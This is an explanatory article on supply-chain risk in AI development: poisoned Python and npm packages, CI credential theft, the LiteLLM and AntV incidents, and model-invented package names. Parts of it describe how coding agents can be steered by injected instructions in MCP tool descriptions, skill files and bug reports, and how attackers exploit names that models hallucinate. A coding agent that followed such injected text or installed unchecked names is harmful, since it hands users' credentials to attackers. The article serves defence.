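# Supply-chain risk in AI development: packages, build pipelines, registries and agent permissions

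## How AI software is assembled from other people's work

A software supply chain consists of everything that goes into a program from outside the team that writes it: other people's code, the tools that turn source code into a finished product, and the services that deliver both. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters something the victims already use, and the victims' own installers then install the altered version. These attacks are older than modern AI, and most of what they exploit (package managers, build servers, public registries) is part of ordinary software engineering. AI development has added new suppliers, because developers now download trained models from hosting services, connect their applications to several AI companies through a single library, and install add-ons published by strangers for coding agents, which are AI systems that read and write code and run commands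 through tools.

A trust path is a route by which something that other people made or control can run in a team's systems or influence what runs there. Installing a package opens a trust path. So does having a coding agent read a text file before it starts work, because the agent may follow instructions in the file much as a computer executes code.

A hypothetical team of four engineers is building an assistant that answers customers' questions from a company's product manuals. They write a few thousand lines of code, and nearly everything else comes from people they have never met.

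### The gateway and the packages behind it

The assistant needs a language model, and the engineers want to try models from several companies without writing separate code for each. They install a model gateway, a program that accepts requests in one format and routes them to the provider they choose. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway written in Python. The security company Socket puts its downloads at about 23 million a week (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

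The gateway comes as a package, an archive file with a name and a version number that an installer downloads and unpacks. Python's usual installer, pip, gets the file from a package registry, a public service from which anyone can install packages. The main registries are PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python and npm for JavaScript. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines PyPI as open to all Python developers, who may take packages from it and distribute their own there. Each new version of a package is called a release, and nobody has to approve it before pip can install it.

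Once the team has built the assistant on the gateway, the gateway is one of the assistant's dependencies, the packages that a piece of software needs. The gateway has dependencies too. LiteLLM's documentation mentions HTTPX and aiohttp, which make web requests, and certifi, which supplies the list of authorities that vouch for a website's identity. A package that the assistant needs only because another dependency needs it is a transitive dependency. The engineers chose only the gateway, but these packages came with it. Python does not isolate packages from one another, so by default code in any of them can read whatever the gateway can read.

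According to pip's *User Guide*, the command `pip install SomePackage` fetches the latest version of a package, and adding `==1.0.4` fetches only that version. Fixing a component to an exact version is called pinning. It is safer to pin the file's cryptographic hash too, a fingerprint computed from its contents, because pip then rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. According to pip's *Repeatable Installs*, a team that pins only version numbers still trusts PyPI and the certificates that secure the download, whereas a hash also protects against a compromise of PyPI itself. A lock file lists every dependency, including transitive ones, with its version and hash. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that `pip freeze` does not produce a lock file, because it records names and versions but not hashes.

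A pinned package also stays at the same version when its authors fix a security flaw, so someone has to keep updating the pins. A cooldown is a compromise between the risks of missing a fix and installing a malicious release. It makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days. This works because other people tend to find a malicious release soon after it appears. The exposure window is the time between a malicious release's publication and its removal. A team whose cooldown is longer than that window won't install the release.

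### The open model

The engineers prefer to sort incoming questions by subject with a small model that runs on their own server. They download one from a model registry, a service that hosts model files and the code that loads them. Hugging Face is the best known. Most of the download is weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It also includes configuration files, and some models need Python code from the same page to set up the network. Part of the download may therefore be a program, although the engineers think of it as data.

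Such a program is a different hazard from a backdoor in the weights or poisoned training data, which change what the model has learned and show up only in its behaviour, perhaps only when a particular trigger appears. A team can read outside code or text before it takes effect and run it where it can't reach any secrets, but the team can learn almost nothing from reading the weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also classifies payloads in weights or training data separately from hidden instructions in an agent's tools.

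### The pipeline

The team also supplies software to others. Its engineers release a small client library on PyPI that customers can install to call the assistant from their own programs.

The engineers build the library with a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, build and publish software whenever someone changes the shared code. The steps run on a machine called a runner. On GitHub, the code-hosting service, a pipeline groups its steps into jobs. According to GitHub's documentation, all the steps of a job run on the same runner and can therefore share data, so one step can build the application and the next can test it. This is convenient, but it puts a spell-checker or test tool from an outside author on the same machine as the secrets that a later step needs.

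Those secrets are credentials: passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a service. The most important here is the publishing credential, a token that lets its holder release a new version of a package. PyPI calls its own tokens "long-lived", so a thief can use one long after an undetected theft. With trusted publishing, the registry instead accepts a short-lived identity issued to a named pipeline, so no token needs to be stored. A pipeline can also produce a provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source and pipeline that produced a file.

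A tool in a build pipeline may be able to read credentials it doesn't need. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) described the pipeline that their company, LiteLLM, was running in March 2026. All its steps shared one environment, which held fixed credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two services that distribute container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run). The pipeline's security scanner could therefore read all these credentials, though it didn't need any of them.

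### The coding agent, its MCP server and its skill

The engineers write much of their code with a coding agent. Chu defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that tracks its state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions toward a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools. An agent tool is an operation, such as reading a file or running a command, that the model can request and a program around the model performs.

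Some tools come with the agent. For others, the team installs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, which *Skilldex* (2026) describes as a standard interface for exposing tools and resources to agents. The team's server connects the agent to its issue tracker, where customers and engineers write bug reports and requests, and holds an access token for the tracker. The model learns what each tool does from a text description that comes with it. Chu points out that a malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions, and that the agent cannot tell such a server from a legitimate one. This is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent takes text in the material it reads as an instruction. A customer's bug report can also carry such text, even if the server that delivers it is legitimate.

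The team also adds a skill for preparing releases. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The engineers found theirs on skills.sh, one of several public skill registries, which also include ClawHub and SkillsMP (*MalSkills*, 2026). Installing it means copying the folder to a directory the agent searches for skills, such as `.claude/skills/` (*@skills*, 2026).

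*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how an agent uses a skill. A file named SKILL.md contains instructions for when to use the skill and how to build the command that runs it. The agent fills in the command's blanks from the user's request or from outside content. The agent's host program then runs the command on the user's machine with the user's privileges and returns the output to the model, which reads it and continues. The host does not run the skill's setup script automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md at every use. Altering one sentence in that file can therefore change what the agent does later without anyone installing anything new.

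Skills have more kinds of dependencies than packages do. According to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), developers compose them from other skills, software packages and outside services such as MCP servers. A software bill of materials, the usual inventory of what a program contains, draws on package manifests, so it misses the links between skills and services. Bundling hides more of the supply chain. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin is a directory that can hold skills, MCP servers, subagents (helper agents) and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), so an engineer who wants one skill may get the rest with it. An agent may also decide what to install. Skilldex, a package manager for skills, has an MCP server that lets an agent search for and install skills during a session, without the user touching the terminal.

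### Four questions for every trust path

The gateway, the model, the pipeline, the server and the skill have little in common technically, but asking the same four questions reveals the risk in each.

More people than the listed author can change a package. Anyone with the right credential can publish a new version, and the people behind each transitive dependency can change code that the package relies on.

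Components differ in when their code or text takes effect. Some code runs during installation, before an engineer can look at it, and other code runs only when the application starts. Text in a skill takes effect each time the agent reads it.

The credentials a component can reach determine how much damage it can do if compromised, and they depend far more on where the component runs than on what it is for. A formatting tool that can read a publishing credential is as dangerous as the publishing step itself.

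On PyPI, the people who would notice a change to a package are mostly outsiders. PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, and it works with security researchers who scan packages and report malware. It also takes reports from ordinary users. A skill with a few dozen users has far fewer people who might notice a change.

The table gives the answers to the questions for the team's current setup, in which the gateway is unpinned and the agent runs under each engineer's own account.

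| Trust path | Who can change it? | When does it take effect? | Which credentials can it reach? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway and its dependencies | Anyone able to publish a release of the gateway or of any package beneath it | At the next install, or when Python starts | Keys for every model provider; the gateway's database password | Outside researchers and users, after publication |
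| Open model | Whoever controls the model's page on the registry | When the team's program loads the model | Whatever the model server holds, such as cloud keys | Other users of the model; the team only if it compares hashes |
| Release pipeline | Engineers who can edit its steps; authors of every tool it fetches | At the next change to the shared code | The publishing credential, and any other secret on the runner | A colleague, for the team's own edits; perhaps nobody, for a fetched tool |
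| MCP server | Its publisher, and its operator if it runs on an outside machine | Descriptions when the agent reads them; code when the agent calls a tool | The issue-tracker token; on a laptop, also the engineer's files and keys | An engineer who rereads the tool descriptions |
| Skill | Its author, and the authors of whatever it depends on | Text at every use; scripts when the agent runs them | Everything the engineer's account can open | An engineer who compares a new copy with the old one |
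| Issues and web pages that the agent reads | Anyone who can write them, customers included | As soon as the agent reads them | Everything the agent's tools can reach | An engineer who checks each command before it runs |

The team could change several of these answers in an afternoon. If it pins the gateway by hash, it gets a new release only when an engineer decides to adopt it. If it moves the publishing step to a separate job, the tests no longer run alongside the publishing credential. The first column is harder to shorten because its entries come from using other people's work at all.

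### Why AI development is exposed

A model gateway is an unusually valuable target because it is built to hold keys for many providers at once, whereas an ordinary library might sit near one or two secrets. Help Net Security relays a warning from Socket that cloud identities and database connection strings can also sit alongside a LiteLLM installation. LiteLLM now advertises one control plane for models, agents and MCP servers, so credentials for an agent's tools can end up in the same place as the model keys.

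LiteLLM encrypts provider keys in its database with a key derived from a single environment variable, a setting that the running program reads. This protects the provider keys if someone copies the database, but not if malicious code runs inside the gateway, because that code can read the variable too. According to LiteLLM, request logs and cached prompts are stored in plain text. LiteLLM also tells operators never to change the variable, because doing so would make the stored entries unrecoverable. A leaked variable is therefore awkward to replace.

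Developers also tend to install the newest version of a package. PyPI estimated that between 40 and 50 percent of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version. It compared downloads of the malicious releases while they were available with LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute. That rate is a weekly average and a weekday is probably busier, so the true share may be somewhat lower. PyPI gives no such estimate for packages outside AI, so the figure cannot show that AI developers are more careless than others. They may have more reason to update quickly, though, since a gateway like LiteLLM has to keep up with each provider's new models.

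AI agents can act on what they read. An older program that displays a bug report cannot follow instructions in it, but a coding agent might, using the engineer's privileges. The material agents read also lacks some protections that packages have. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* reports that skills are not yet published with the lock files, update bots and automated checks that mature package ecosystems use to keep out versions with known flaws.

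Stolen credentials let one of these exposures lead to another. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects tokens from the machines of developers who installed the latest version of a package, and attackers use those tokens to put the malware into more packages. Attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM in March 2026 and, using stolen GitHub tokens, again in October. The token that publishes the imaginary team's client library is therefore worth protecting for the sake of customers, because the team is on the trust path of everyone who installs the library.

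## How package installs bring in outside code

The command `pip install litellm` specifies only a package name. pip then has to find that name on a registry, pick a version and collect any other packages that version needs. People outside the team influence each of these steps.

### From a name to a set of files

pip starts with a package index, which lists the files available under each name. By default it uses PyPI's index, and a team can add others, such as a private one for its internal packages. PyPI gives a free name to the first person who registers it, so a typing error produces either an error message or a stranger's package.

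The index lists every version under the name, with separate files for different operating systems where needed. If the engineer has not pinned a version, pip takes the highest one that works on her machine. npm projects usually record a range instead, such as `^1.4.0`, which accepts any later version below 2.0.0. Either way, an attacker who can publish under the right name only has to give the malicious release the next version number.

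Every package also lists its own dependencies, mostly as version ranges, and pip looks up and chooses a version of each one in the same way. After attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway in March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned anyone whose project had installed it as an unpinned dependency of another package, such as an agent framework or an MCP server.

### When the code runs

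Python packages come as wheels or source distributions. A wheel is a ready-built archive, and pip copies its files into site-packages, the directory where Python looks for packages. A source distribution has to be built first, and the build runs code that the package's author wrote. An npm package can run code more directly, by declaring scripts for npm to run during the install. A script that runs at the start is called a preinstall hook.

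In October 2026, an attacker used such a hook against Tensorlake, which sells cloud sandboxes, isolated environments for running AI agents and AI-generated code. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), the attacker pushed files to the project's repository under a maintainer's name, and the project's own release process then published version 0.5.144 of its npm package. The preinstall hook started a hidden program that collected npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys, and the configuration and MCP files of several coding tools, including Claude and Cursor.

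Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's summary of the incident, explains that Tensorlake's sandboxes contain the agents' code, but the package installs directly on a developer's workstation, an application server or a pipeline's runner. The sandboxes therefore did not protect developers, who could lose their credentials by installing the package, without importing it or starting a sandbox. The malware also wrote settings files for Claude Code and the editor VS Code into any repository it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened the project in either program.

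npm users can switch off install scripts with the option `--ignore-scripts`, which would have stopped Tensorlake's hook. It does nothing against code that runs at import, the moment when a program loads the package. The malicious 2.4.6 release of Mistral's Python client worked this way in May 2026. LiteLLM reported that its gateway was safe from that release because it calls Mistral's servers directly and never installs or imports the client.

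In September, an attacker put the same malware into two packages from MemTensor, which makes memory systems for AI agents. The packages were the Python library MemoryOS and an npm plugin for the agent program OpenClaw. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reported that the Python version ran on import and the npm version ran when OpenClaw started, so `--ignore-scripts` blocked neither and a check of install hooks alone could miss both. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* adds that the plugin ran the malware again each time a user's prompt triggered a memory lookup, and that it exposed the prompts to the attacker.

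Python also runs some code before any program begins. When the interpreter starts, it reads files ending in `.pth` from site-packages. These files normally add directories to Python's search path, but Python executes any line in them that begins with `import`. It also loads a module named `sitecustomize` if it finds one.

According to Endor Labs researchers cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, both malicious March releases of LiteLLM ran their payload when a program imported an altered file, and the second, 1.82.8, also installed a `.pth` file that ran it whenever Python started. PyPI's incident report describes the malware as running on install. That is nearly right for 1.82.8, since the next Python process would trigger it, but the payload in 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the gateway's server file.

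The October release, 1.107.0, used both start-up mechanisms. This complicates cleanup, because running `pip` to check for the bad version starts the malware again. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports that the security company GMO Flatt Security compared the package on PyPI with the source on GitHub and found three extra files.

| Moment | What sets the code off | Incident | Does `--ignore-scripts` or its equivalent help? |
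|---|---|---|---|
| Install | npm runs a preinstall hook | Tensorlake 0.5.144 | Yes |
| Import | A program loads the package | Mistral client 2.4.6, LiteLLM 1.82.7, MemoryOS 2.0.34 | No |
| Start of a host program | OpenClaw loads its plugin | MemTensor's npm plugin | No |
| Interpreter start | Any Python process begins | LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 | No |

### How attackers get a package installed

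PyPI says that most of the malware it receives arrives as newly created packages. Some use lookalike names to catch people who mistype, which is known as typosquatting. Others have ordinary names, and the attackers hope to persuade people to install them. An attacker needs only an account to publish either kind. In a newer variant, attackers register package names that language models tend to invent.

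A public package can also be installed in place of an internal one with the same name. The neural network library PyTorch publishes test builds every night, and in December 2022 these depended on a package called `torchtriton` that existed only on PyTorch's own index. Someone registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package. PyTorch's install command pointed pip at both indexes, and pip combined the results and chose the copy on PyPI. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly build on Linux through pip received the malicious package, even though they had not mistyped a name and PyTorch's own index had not been compromised. The project then renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it.

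Hijacking a package that people already use is more efficient, because the attacker reaches its existing users without having to persuade anyone to install it. In the March LiteLLM attack, the attackers stole a publishing credential through a security scanner in the company's pipeline. It is less clear how the MemTensor attacker got in. SC Media reports that the security company Socket suspects a compromised account, because the npm releases did not come from the project's normal pipeline. Antipov reports that another company, SafeDep, traced the attack to altered workflows in MemTensor's own repositories. Both agree that the project had published legitimate versions before, so users had no warning from its reputation.

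A worm is malware that automates the cycle PyPI described, stealing tokens and using them to poison more packages. The AntV attack of May 2026, part of a wave that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud, began with one npm maintainer account connected to AntV, a family of charting libraries. The Hacker News reports that the attacker published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages. SafeDep counts 637 versions of 317 packages, all published within 22 minutes. One of the packages, echarts-for-react, has roughly 1.1 million downloads a week.

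The worm's method uses the registry's ordinary functions:

1. It checks with npm that a stolen token still works.
2. It lists the packages that the token's owner maintains and downloads them.
3. It inserts the malware and a preinstall hook into each one.
4. It raises the version number and republishes the package under the owner's name.

In 630 of the 637 versions SafeDep counted, the attacker also added an optional dependency that fetched a second copy of the malware through one of AntV's legitimate GitHub repositories.

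The number of machines the worm stole credentials from is uncertain. When its main channels failed, the worm used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and put the data it had taken there. More than 2,500 repositories carried its marker, and StepSecurity, a security company, treats that number as a lower bound on the environments that lost credentials. The count would miss victims whose data left through a main channel, which supports StepSecurity's reading, but it would include some victims more than once if one token created several repositories.

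TeamPCP, the group that researchers hold responsible for the wave, had released the worm's entire source code only days earlier. An unknown person soon uploaded a near-copy to npm, so defenders can no longer assume that one group is behind every such worm. The MemTensor malware could also republish packages, but Antipov reports that researchers had confirmed only the two original packages as infected, so a worm that can spread has not necessarily spread.

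### Estimating the number of bad installs

A simple formula gives the number of times people install a malicious release of a popular package:

bad installs = installs per minute × exposure window in minutes × share of installs that take the newest version

PyPI based its estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installs were unpinned during the March attack on downloads of the malicious versions, which were available for 152 minutes. At 1,700 installs per minute, there would have been 258,400 malicious installs if everyone had taken the newest version. PyPI recorded 119,000 malicious downloads, about 46 percent of that number.

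The share is calculated from the other figures, so any error in them affects it. PyPI's rate comes from a weekly total of 15 to 20 million installs, which gives a share of 53 percent at the low end and 39 percent at the high end. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports roughly 3.4 million downloads a day and a window of about three hours, which would lower the share to 28 percent. LiteLLM reports that the versions were live for about 40 minutes, but at 1,700 installs a minute that allows only 68,000 installs in total, fewer than the malicious downloads PyPI recorded, so PyPI's longer window is more plausible.

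The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the cloud security company Wiz, reports about 49,000 downloads of the October release between 11:39 and 13:20 UTC, or about 485 a minute over 101 minutes. Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week averages about 2,280 a minute.

| Attack on LiteLLM | Installs a minute | Window | Installs in the window | Bad downloads | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
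| March, PyPI's figures | 1,700 | 152 min | 258,400 | 119,000 | 46% |
| March, Snyk's rate and window | 2,360 | 180 min | 425,000 | 119,000 | 28% |
| October, Wiz's count and Socket's rate | 2,280 | 101 min | 230,000 | 49,000 | 21% |

The figures are too inconsistent to show that the share of people taking the newest version halved between March and October, or that PyPI's advice caused any drop. PyPI counted the March downloads itself, whereas Wiz took October's from ClickPy, a public dashboard of PyPI download data, and the two may not filter out automated copying in the same way. The weekly rates also come from different organisations and don't measure traffic in the hours concerned. Using Snyk's rate and window for March removes most of the apparent drop.

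The October count also leaves out container images. Help Net Security reports that images with tags such as `latest` and `main-stable` served the bad build from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, well after PyPI had quarantined the package. In March the official image was safe because LiteLLM built it from pinned dependencies. The download counts for both months don't equal the number of victims, since a single pipeline can download a package many times a day.

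A small number of installs can understate the risk of a malicious release. Tensorlake's package gets about 12,000 downloads a week, or 1.2 a minute, and Mishcon de Reya says that researchers detected the malicious release after about 11 minutes. At that rate, only around 13 people or machines installed it before detection. But if the release contains a worm, one of those 13 might hold the publishing credential for a package with a million users, which the worm could use to spread.

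### What a lock file changes

A team can control how often its pipeline runs and whether each run installs the newest version of a package. Suppose the four engineers' pipeline runs 20 times a day at even intervals and installs the newest version of the gateway each time. A window of 152 minutes is about a tenth of a day, so the team should expect about two bad installs from an attack like the one in March.

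With a lock file, every run installs the listed versions with matching hashes, so the team no longer installs the newest version automatically. New code arrives only when an engineer refreshes the file. If she does so once a week at a random time, the chance that the refresh falls within the 152-minute window is about 1.5 percent. PyPI recommends lock files to anyone who develops an application with its packages.

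But if the refresh falls within the window, the lock file records the malicious version together with its correct hash. Later installs will pass the hash check, and a company's internal mirror may keep supplying the file after PyPI has removed it. A lock file also covers only the project that contains it, so it doesn't cover a tool that a developer downloads and runs with a single command, as many do with MCP servers, or a container image fetched by the tag `latest`.

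### What a cooldown changes

A three-day cooldown (4,320 minutes) is 28 times as long as the March window. With this cooldown, the expected number of bad installs is zero if somebody finds and removes the release within three days.

The record of cooldowns, which hold back new releases for a set time, is mostly encouraging. PyPI's March incident report gives a total exposure of 3 hours and 42 minutes for Telnyx, a second package that the attackers poisoned. LiteLLM's October release was on PyPI for less than two hours. GMO Flatt Security, whose product holds back new PyPI releases for three days, told ITmedia that none of the product's users suffered harm in October. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with these short exposures. The PyTorch case is an exception, because the malicious package stayed up for five days over the Christmas holiday and a three-day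 cooldown would have let it through on the fourth. Pinning by hash would have rejected it on all five days.

PyPI suggests that developers set the cooldown once for their whole machine so that it applies to every install. In March, the installer uv accepted a relative setting such as "3 days", while pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date. PyPI expected pip 26.1, due in April, to add the relative setting. A cooldown works well with a lock file because it limits which versions can enter the file when an engineer refreshes it.

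The most common complaint about cooldowns is that they delay security fixes as well as malware. PyPI acknowledges this and advises teams to pair a cooldown with a scanner that checks their dependencies for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used programs that propose updates, ignore the cooldown by default when an update fixes a security flaw. An engineer can also lift the cooldown by hand for one install, and PyPI's example names the exact version to fetch.

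These exceptions help only when someone has announced that the release is a fix. A fix published without a warning still has to wait. For most packages a three-day wait seems reasonable, since an attacker still has to find and reach a vulnerable system, whereas a malicious release runs on its own once installed. The case for waiting is weaker for a gateway that faces the public internet, so a team that runs one should follow its security notices directly and be ready to override the cooldown on the same day.

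Another objection is that somebody has to install a malicious release before anyone discovers it, so if every installer waited three days, it might go unnoticed until the fourth. The March attack gives this some support. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026), it came to light when the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine failed, and argues that better-written code would have escaped notice. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and 13 user reports in all.

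Discovery was much faster in October, when several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). At that morning's average rate, about 2,900 downloads had already taken place by then, so the timing can't prove that the companies would have found it without any ordinary users. But scanning companies examine the contents of new releases, and they can be the first to install a package, on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

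According to the October timeline, PyPI quarantined the release about 95 minutes after the first companies noticed it, so most of the damage happened while people who knew about the problem were getting it removed. A cooldown protects users during that delay whether or not early installers helped discover the problem. Since March, PyPI has described a faster process in which a report from a trusted researcher can trigger an automatic quarantine.

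Malware that hides from scanners is a more serious problem. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Island traced back to September and that was still active in December. One package, `mailreader`, contained a working mail parser and a hidden payload that decrypted itself only if the same Python process had already loaded `requests`, a popular package for making web requests. A scanner that tested `mailreader` alone detected nothing wrong, but the payload ran for developers who had already imported `requests`. The malicious data and the code that loaded it were also in separate packages from different accounts, so neither package looked dangerous by itself. Once active, the malware installed a `.pth` file that remained after the package was removed.

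The same malware fetched more code from a web page that its operator could change at any time. The October LiteLLM release had a similar component, which checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when Socket looked at it on the day of the attack. An attacker could use this design to keep a release harmless until every cooldown had expired, so teams that rely on cooldowns still need to limit what an install, or any Python process, can reach, starting with the publishing credential.

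## When an AI model chooses the package

Developers now take package suggestions from language models, and a coding agent may run the install command itself. Sometimes the model suggests a package that doesn't exist, an error researchers call a package hallucination. The install command normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, it installs the attacker's code.

### Why models invent package names

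A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from the likely continuations of the text so far. It writes the package name after `pip install` the same way, without checking PyPI unless it has a search tool and uses it.

Python package names are harder for a model to guess because the name a program imports can differ from the name a developer installs. A program that uses the OpenCV image library contains the line `import cv2`, but the package is `opencv-python`. Churilov (2026) suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and that several AI companies train on the same tutorials. Models also overextend naming conventions. For example, they suggest installing `@ember/service`, which looks like an npm package but exists only inside the main package of the Ember web framework.

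Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the resulting attack in 2023. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the name "slopsquatting" to Andrew Nesbitt in April 2025. According to Nesbitt's *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), they had been discussing how a registry's logs of failed lookups could reveal which missing names developers try to install, and so which names would be most useful to an attacker.

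### How often models do it

Later studies compare their results with those of *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which was presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. The researchers used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the others from the descriptions of real packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in each answer. They also asked the model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original question, then checked every name against the registries' lists.

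The first version of *We Have a Package for You!* reports that 19.7 percent of the packages the models recommended did not exist. These nonexistent packages had 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones, so the overall figure mostly reflects the open-source models of early 2024.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models. Churilov calls them all frontier models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are their makers' smaller and cheaper versions. Each model answered the same 39,969 prompts once, giving 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov looked up every suspicious name on the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model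 wrote it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Refusals or answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
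| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented package mentions but the lowest share of answers containing one, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better at a higher one. DeepSeek's service does not keep model versions fixed, and its replies sometimes named a different model from the one Churilov requested.

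The range in the study's title is the spread between models in how often they invent packages, which has narrowed since 2024. That year, the average rates for commercial and open-source models were more than 16 percentage points apart. The five models of 2026 are within 1.4 points of each other, and the open-weight DeepSeek model falls among the commercial ones. The lowest rate has not improved, at 3.59 percent for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and 3.63 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026.

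The narrower range may not apply to small models that developers run on their own machines. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including the very small Qwen-1.5b and DeepSeek-1.3b, and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named did not exist. The comparison with 2024 is also approximate, because Churilov counted only names in install commands and import statements and asked the models no follow-up questions.

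Small decisions about what to count as an error change these rates a good deal. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 4.62 to 6.10 percent, partly because they counted correct import statements such as `import cv2` as errors. In the study of eight models, the Python rate would have been 32.3 percent if modules that come with Python had been counted as invented packages.

The choice of questions matters even more. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, gave six models 189 realistic tasks using well-known libraries. After allowing for differences between import and package names, they found no invented imports in 1,134 answers. When they asked for code using obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of 600 answers contained an invented import. Developers who stick to popular libraries probably see far fewer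 invented names than Churilov's rates suggest, and those who use niche libraries may see more.

### From an invented name to a hostile install

An invented name is harmless until three things happen: models suggest it repeatedly, an attacker registers it, and somebody installs it without checking.

Many invented package names recur. Spracklen's team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43 percent of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find useful names by asking a model ordinary questions and noting which invented names repeat. Churilov estimates that a search as large as the 2026 study would cost about $1,160.

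All five models in Churilov's study invented 104 of the same package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, but they account for 42 percent of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Attackers could not register all of them, because npm reserves some prefixes for the organisations that own them and PyPI prohibits certain names. PyPI's security team and Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list and judged that an outsider could register 53 of the names.

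Attackers appear to have registered few of these names so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282. One was an npm package that contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The list of shared names became public by mistake the day after Churilov sent it privately to PyPI and Socket. This had no visible effect on registrations, as about 1 percent of names were registered whether or not they were on the list. The groups were small, though, and the comparison could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10 percent. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

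Models kept suggesting a package called `huggingface-cli` that didn't exist, so Lanyado published a harmless one under that name to test whether people would install it. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports 30,000 downloads in three months. As with LiteLLM, the number of people who downloaded it was probably smaller.

A simple formula combines these conditions:

hostile installs = answers × share with an invented name × share of those names an attacker holds × share installed unchecked

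Suppose a company's developers get 10,000 coding answers a month and 3 percent of them contain one invented package name. If the developers try to install half of those names without looking them up, they make 150 attempts, all of which fail if nobody has registered the names. If an attacker registers one of the 104 shared names, some of those attempts can succeed. Each shared name made up, on average, about 0.4 percent of the mentions of invented names in Churilov's data. At that rate, the company should expect 0.6 hostile installs a month, or one about every seven weeks. If the attacker instead registers a name that appeared only once in the data, the company should expect one hostile install in three and a half years.

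The company's numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the rate at which a model invents package names is a poor measure of risk on its own. Halving that rate would halve the number of hostile installs, while the attacker's choice of name changes the number by a factor of 26.

No study discussed here documents a mass compromise that began with a package name invented by a model. The malicious npm package in Churilov's data is the closest case, and Churilov reports no victims. In the large incidents of 2026, such as those at LiteLLM and AntV, attackers took over packages that people already used.

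### Checking names and restricting them

The simplest defence is a program that looks up every suggested name and rejects any that the registry does not list. It needs a table matching import names to package names, or it will reject correct code that uses `cv2`. With the table it catches every unregistered name, but it cannot detect a name that an attacker has registered, because PyPI then gives the same response as for any other package. Spracklen and colleagues' *Package Hallucinations* (2025) adds that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a GitHub repository, so a developer who looks further may also be fooled.

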